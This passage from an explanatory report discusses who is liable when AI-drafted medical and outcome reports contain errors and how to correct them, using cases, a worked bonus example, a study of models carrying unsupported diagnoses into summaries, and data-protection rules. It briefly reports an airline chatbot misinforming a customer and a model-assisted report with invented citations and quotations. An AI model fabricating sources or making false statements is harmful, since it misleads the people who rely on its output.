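No published decision appears to cover a case in which a model drafts an outcome report, a person reviews it and a partner acts on an error. Healthcare Brew (2025) found no notable malpractice suits over AI of any kind as of April 2025. Cases about AI note-taking have since reached American courts. But the ones described by EisnerAmper, a consultancy, concern whether patients consented to the recording, and the courts had not yet ruled on the main arguments. Disputes between a supplier and an insurer may also end in private settlements.

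The nearest decision on AI and careless statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The award was a few hundred dollars and the decision binds no other court, but the reasoning would apply easily to a report. An organisation that sends out a statement can't avoid responsibility for it by blaming the software. No human had reviewed the chatbot's message, so the tribunal did not decide whether a review would have been a defence.

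An Australian dispute in 2025 looks more like the diabetes report, though it never reached a court. The consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a report on the welfare system that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a judgment. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model for part of the work. The government dealt with Deloitte rather than the company that supplied the model, and Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee.

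Developers have had some success in arguing that the doctor is responsible. Bettelheim and Owens describe an Alabama case in which a patient died after screening with software for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The licences of drafting tools often contain similar terms, so a clause such as "a clinician must review all output" protects the developer as well as the patient.

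By contrast, a more recent ruling by a Florida judge allowed claims that treated a companion chatbot app as a product with a defective design, in a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used it. Observer notes that the parties settled in January 2026 before any appeal, so the ruling set no precedent. The suit also concerned a child's death, whereas product liability seldom covers a business that has only lost money.

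Anyone who sues may find the defendants blaming each other. Cohen told Medical Brief that the parties may also have contracts that shift liability between them, or indemnity claims of their own. A patient or partner who isn't party to those contracts may not know they exist.

### The bonus the programme did not earn

Suppose the diabetes contract pays $100,000 if at least 35% of enrolled patients end with an HbA1c below 7.0%, and counts a missing result as not reaching the target. With 400 enrolled, the programme needs 140 patients to reach the target and has 96, or 24%. The report states that the programme "brought 40% of patients to target". The reviewer divides 96 by the 240 patients who had a final result, gets 40% and approves the sentence. The medical director signs the report, and the insurer pays.

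The programme has the weakest position. The contract's condition for the fee was not met, so the insurer can ask for the $100,000 back without proving that anyone was careless. If the fee had been graded instead of all-or-nothing, the claim would be for the difference between the fee at 40% and the fee at 24%. The programme also has to explain why nobody compared the report with the contract's definition. If someone there knew the correct figure and left the sentence unchanged, the insurer could allege fraud, which is far more serious than breach of contract.

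The director's responsibility depends on what the director knew. The bonus depended on one percentage, and the draft put it on the side of the threshold that earned the bonus, so the director should have questioned that figure before signing. "The reviewer had checked it" is a reasonable answer only if the director had asked what the check covered. The insurer would have little reason to sue the director personally, unless the director had certified the result in a separate statement or knew it was wrong.

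The reviewer can be asked why they let the word "patients" through when 160 of them had no result. If the reviewer had the contract and enough time, they failed at the assigned task. If nobody supplied the contract, the reviewer couldn't know that the payment depended on everyone enrolled, although the sentence was misleading anyway. If the reviewer objected and the director released the report regardless, the reviewer did their job, but only a written record of the objection would prove it.

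The developer will point out that it never saw the contract, that its licence requires human review, and that 40% is correct for the patients measured. These are good answers unless it advertised that the tool checks denominators or contract definitions. Even if the developer advertised this and promised an indemnity, a cap would limit what the programme recovers. If the programme pays $20,000 a year for the software and the cap is one year's fees, the programme still bears at least $80,000 of the loss.

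The insurer may also have to explain why it missed the error. If the report included both the 400 people enrolled and the 96 who reached the target, the insurer's staff could have worked out 24% in a few seconds. Missing the error wouldn't usually defeat the insurer's claim under the contract, but it could reduce or defeat a claim for negligent misrepresentation, because the insurer has to show that it was reasonable to rely on the 40%. If the bonus came from an employer's health fund, the employer may ask why the insurer didn't check the figure.

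The dispute is much harder to resolve if the contract doesn't specify how to count missing results. The programme could then argue that it may have earned the bonus, since it needs only 44 more patients to reach the target. That is 27.5% of the 160 without two readings, well below the 40% among those measured. The insurer would reply that the missing patients probably did worse, and that a supplier claiming a bonus should have the results to support it. But if the insurer has already paid and wants its money back, it would normally have to prove that the programme missed the target, which is difficult without the missing results.

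Under the AMA's four criteria, the programme bears most of the accountability in the original case, and within the programme the director bears more than the reviewer. The director had the authority to stop the report and access to the contract, and could have prevented the error by asking one question about the denominator. The reviewer's share grows with the time, documents and authority the programme actually provided.

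## Correcting a report after it has been sent

Once the insurer has copied the 40% figure into a spreadsheet and paid the bonus, editing the original report won't correct the spreadsheet or reverse the payment. Other computer systems can also act on an error, as probably happened when the man in London received his screening invitation.

### How an error gets into later summaries

A model that summarises a patient's record also reads whatever earlier models wrote there. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026) tested what happens when one of those earlier texts contains an unsupported diagnosis. The study used the records of 300 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, an American research database that predates language models.

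For each test, one model reworded a passage from a patient's notes without changing its meaning. It then made a second version that also mentioned, as a possibility, a diagnosis the patient's record did not appear to contain. Another model read the whole record, once with each version, and each time wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The team counted the diagnosis as carried over if it appeared only in the summary of the record that mentioned it.

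Gemma-4-26B-A4B, an open model from Google and the main one tested, repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when the condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. That difference could be due to chance. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first kind of case and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. The models nearly always kept the word "possible" or something like it, and they turned the suggestion into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of cases in any test.

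The two models whose ordinary summaries scored highest for accuracy repeated the false diagnosis most often. This may be because a model that follows the record closely also repeats its errors. General quality scores did not show the problem either. Only two of 70 comparisons between summaries of altered and unaltered records showed a statistically clear difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. A reviewer who checked such a summary against the record would probably approve it, because the record now contains the diagnosis.

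A clinician on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered records, and agreed with the automated scoring on 22. But the clinician judged only 14 of the 24 inserted diagnoses to be unsupported, and considered most of the others reasonable for the patient. Seven of the 14 carried over, and five of those seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The team had chosen half of the pairs from cases where the scoring showed a carry-over, so seven in 14 is not a typical rate.

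The insertions were artificial, and the experiment covered only one round of copying. In a real record, a second summary could repeat the diagnosis, and a third model could then find it in two places. Liu and colleagues tested neither this nor whether a later correction stops a model from repeating the error.

For group figures, the closest evidence comes from medical research. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled their data with other trials. Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the combined result in 8.4% of the calculations. In 157 documents, guideline writers had used a total of 68 reviews with distorted conclusions. Many retracted trials have worse problems than a wrong denominator, but an incorrect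 figure from an outcome report can spread the same way once someone combines it with others.

### The correction, step by step

The organisation first establishes which version it sent and to whom. If it ties each approval to one exact file, the sending log should show both. The list of recipients has to include anyone who receives automatic extracts, and the organisation has to ask the direct recipients whether they forwarded the report.

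Next, someone judges whether a recipient may have acted on the error. If a discharge summary gives the wrong dose of a blood thinner, a clinician should phone the family doctor, and the patient if necessary, before anyone investigates how the error arose. For the diabetes report, the programme would check whether the insurer has paid the bonus and whether anyone plans to use the 40% figure in another decision.

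The notice then tells recipients what was wrong, what is correct and what they should do. "Please find an updated version attached" isn't enough, because the recipient would have to compare two documents to find the change, and many won't.

A replacement report needs clear labelling. *Recommendations for reporting results of diagnostic genomic testing*, which gives detailed guidance for genetics laboratories, says an amended report must state that it supersedes all earlier versions and highlight what has changed. The laboratory sends it to every clinician associated with the original referral and keeps the original report. *Let us talk about mistakes*, an article on medical errors, adds that the author should sign and date the new version and explain the change. Keeping the original matters because someone may later need to know what a doctor or insurer had read when they made a decision.

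If the original report stays in the record, a drafting tool may read it along with the corrected one. The organisation should therefore store superseded reports where people can find them but the tool can't. *Let us talk about mistakes* also recommends including the original text in the new report, which helps human readers but puts the false diagnosis back into the model's input.

The sender then asks each recipient to confirm that they have replaced their copy. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process*, a review of laboratory mistakes, warns that doctors can overlook a revised result. It cites a study in which staff had recorded telling the responsible person about only 58% of corrections. They may have passed on some of the others without recording it, which would leave no way to check.

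Research on retractions gives a stronger reason not to rely on recipients to notice a correction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites a finding that over 94% of citations made after a retraction in biomedicine don't mention it, often because the citing authors don't know about it. Readers usually have to find retraction notices themselves, but a hospital with a list of recipients can do much better by phoning those who haven't replied.

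The same error may be in other reports from the same model and template. If the diabetes template always puts "of patients" after a percentage of those measured, a text search will find every affected report. An invented diagnosis is harder to trace because the next one will be different. The organisation can look for a shared cause, such as a missing data feed, and recheck a sample of reports produced under the same conditions. Even if 20 reports chosen at random from several hundred contain no such error, up to about 14% of the whole set could still have one (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05).

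Finally, the organisation records why the review missed the error. A useful entry identifies something the organisation can fix before the next report, such as "The reviewer had the data table but not the contract, so nobody checked which denominator applied." An entry such as "The reviewer was careless" is rarely useful. The organisation can also add the error to its collection of past mistakes, which supplies the errors planted in drafts to test reviewers.

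### A model notice for the 40% figure

The programme could send the insurer something like this:

> **Correction to the six-month diabetes report sent on 14 July (version 1)**
>
> The report said that the programme "brought 40% of patients to target". That figure covers only the 240 patients with two HbA1c readings. Of all 400 patients enrolled, 96 (24%) had a recorded result below 7.0% at the end, and we have no result for 160. Some of the 96 may already have been below 7.0% when they joined, so the figures do not show how many people the programme brought to target. Our contract bases the bonus on all enrolled patients and counts missing results as not reaching the target, so the correct figure for the bonus is 24%, below the 35% threshold. Please do not use the 40% figure for this or any other payment decision. Please replace version 1 with the attached version 2, which highlights the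 changes, and confirm by 28 July that you have done so. Please also tell us by then who else has received the report or the figure. Dr Example will phone you today about the payment already made.

The notice quotes the incorrect sentence so that the insurer can find it in its own documents. It also states how the correction affects the bonus, though the programme might prefer to let the insurer work that out. Calling the change a "clarification of the denominator" would be another framing error.

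### What the law requires

Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay, and to have incomplete data completed. Under Article 19, the organisation must tell each recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the patient asks, it must also say who the recipients are. Article 19 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has the same wording.

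Article 19 refers to corrections made under Article 16, which sets out a patient's right to correction. It is less explicit about mistakes a hospital finds itself. But Article 5 requires the hospital to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data, so it would struggle to justify waiting for the patient to complain.

The American rule depends more clearly on a request. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Amendment of protected health information* (45 CFR 164.526, 2020) lets patients ask a health provider or insurer covered by the federal privacy rules to amend a record about them. The organisation has 60 days to act and can extend this once by up to 30 days. It can refuse if the record is accurate and complete, or if another organisation created it and is still available to amend it. A family doctor who holds a hospital's faulty summary could therefore refer the patient back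 to the hospital.

If the organisation accepts a patient's request for a correction, it must identify the affected records and attach or link the amendment, but it doesn't have to delete the original entry. It must also get the patient's agreement on whom to notify, then make reasonable efforts to inform the people the patient names and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it to the patient's detriment. Other covered organisations that receive the notice must amend their own records. Relying on requests is a weakness because patients won't ask for corrections to errors they have never seen.

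Laboratories have a stricter duty to correct errors, even if no one requests a correction. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a laboratory that detects an error in a patient's reported results to promptly notify whoever ordered the test and, if applicable, whoever is using the results. The laboratory must also promptly issue a corrected report and keep both the original and the corrected report.

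None of these rules covers the 40% figure, because it describes a group and isn't one patient's data or test result. They could apply if the group were so small that a reader could identify someone, or if the programme had also sent a table of individual results containing an error. Otherwise any duty to notify has to come from the contract, the payer's own rules or the general law on misleading statements. Medicare, for example, generally requires providers to report and return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it. A private insurer can write a similar deadline into its contract, and should state that the deadline covers errors in group figures.

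### The corrected Deloitte report

The Australian welfare report for which Deloitte repaid part of its fee is also a well-documented case of a client receiving a corrected AI-assisted report. This non-clinical report reviewed the rules and the computer system that automatically penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations.

*Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a 237-page report that a government department published on its website in July. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist. The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August, and the department published a revised version in early October.

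Deloitte's new version of its report for the Australian government disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, removed the fabricated quotation and stated that it replaced the July report. It also removed over a dozen fictitious references and footnotes, according to NDTV's *Deloitte to repay Australian government after AI errors found in official report*. The refund was over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

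Deloitte labeled the replacement and disclosed the role of AI, as a good correction should. But Paoli describes the revised version as "quietly published", and readers who had saved the July version would have had no reason to look for another. Deloitte also wrote that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but to judge the claim, a reader would need to know which statements relied on the invented sources and what supports them now.

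### When is an error too small to mention?

Suppose the diabetes report had given the final average as 7.8% instead of 7.9%, and the bonus didn't depend on it. The programme could write to the insurer at once, correct the figure in the next report, or do nothing.

The best argument for telling partners about every error is that the sender often doesn't know how partners use a report. An insurer might combine an average in the report with results from other programmes, or compare it with a cut-off the sender doesn't know about. The sender also has an interest in calling its own errors small. And a partner who hears about only the serious errors can't tell whether the rest of the report was carefully checked.

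The case against reissuing reports for minor errors is mostly that doctors have limited attention. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* notes that a physician may receive up to 1,000 test results a week. If corrected commas and job titles arrive in the same inbox as corrected doses, a busy doctor may miss a corrected dose. Every reissued report also adds another version that recipients could confuse with the others, and staff may stop recording minor errors if each one means writing to ten partners.

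These objections apply to sending an urgent notice for every error, but much less to disclosing every error somewhere. The organisation can log all corrections and send the list with the next report. It should notify a partner immediately if an error could change someone's care, a payment or a conclusion the partner may pass on. If it can't tell how the partner uses the incorrect figure, it should ask or send the notice. The person who decides whether to send a notice should be someone who doesn't benefit from keeping the error quiet.

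The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. The clinician in the study by Liu and colleagues thought that most of the truly unsupported "possible" diagnoses that carried over would lead to unnecessary tests or changes in treatment, even though a "possible" diagnosis looks minor next to a confirmed one. For diagnoses, medicines and test results, it makes sense to notify recipients of every error, as laboratories do. The correction to the 7.8% can wait for the next quarterly report, unless the insurer says that it uses the average to set next year's fee.
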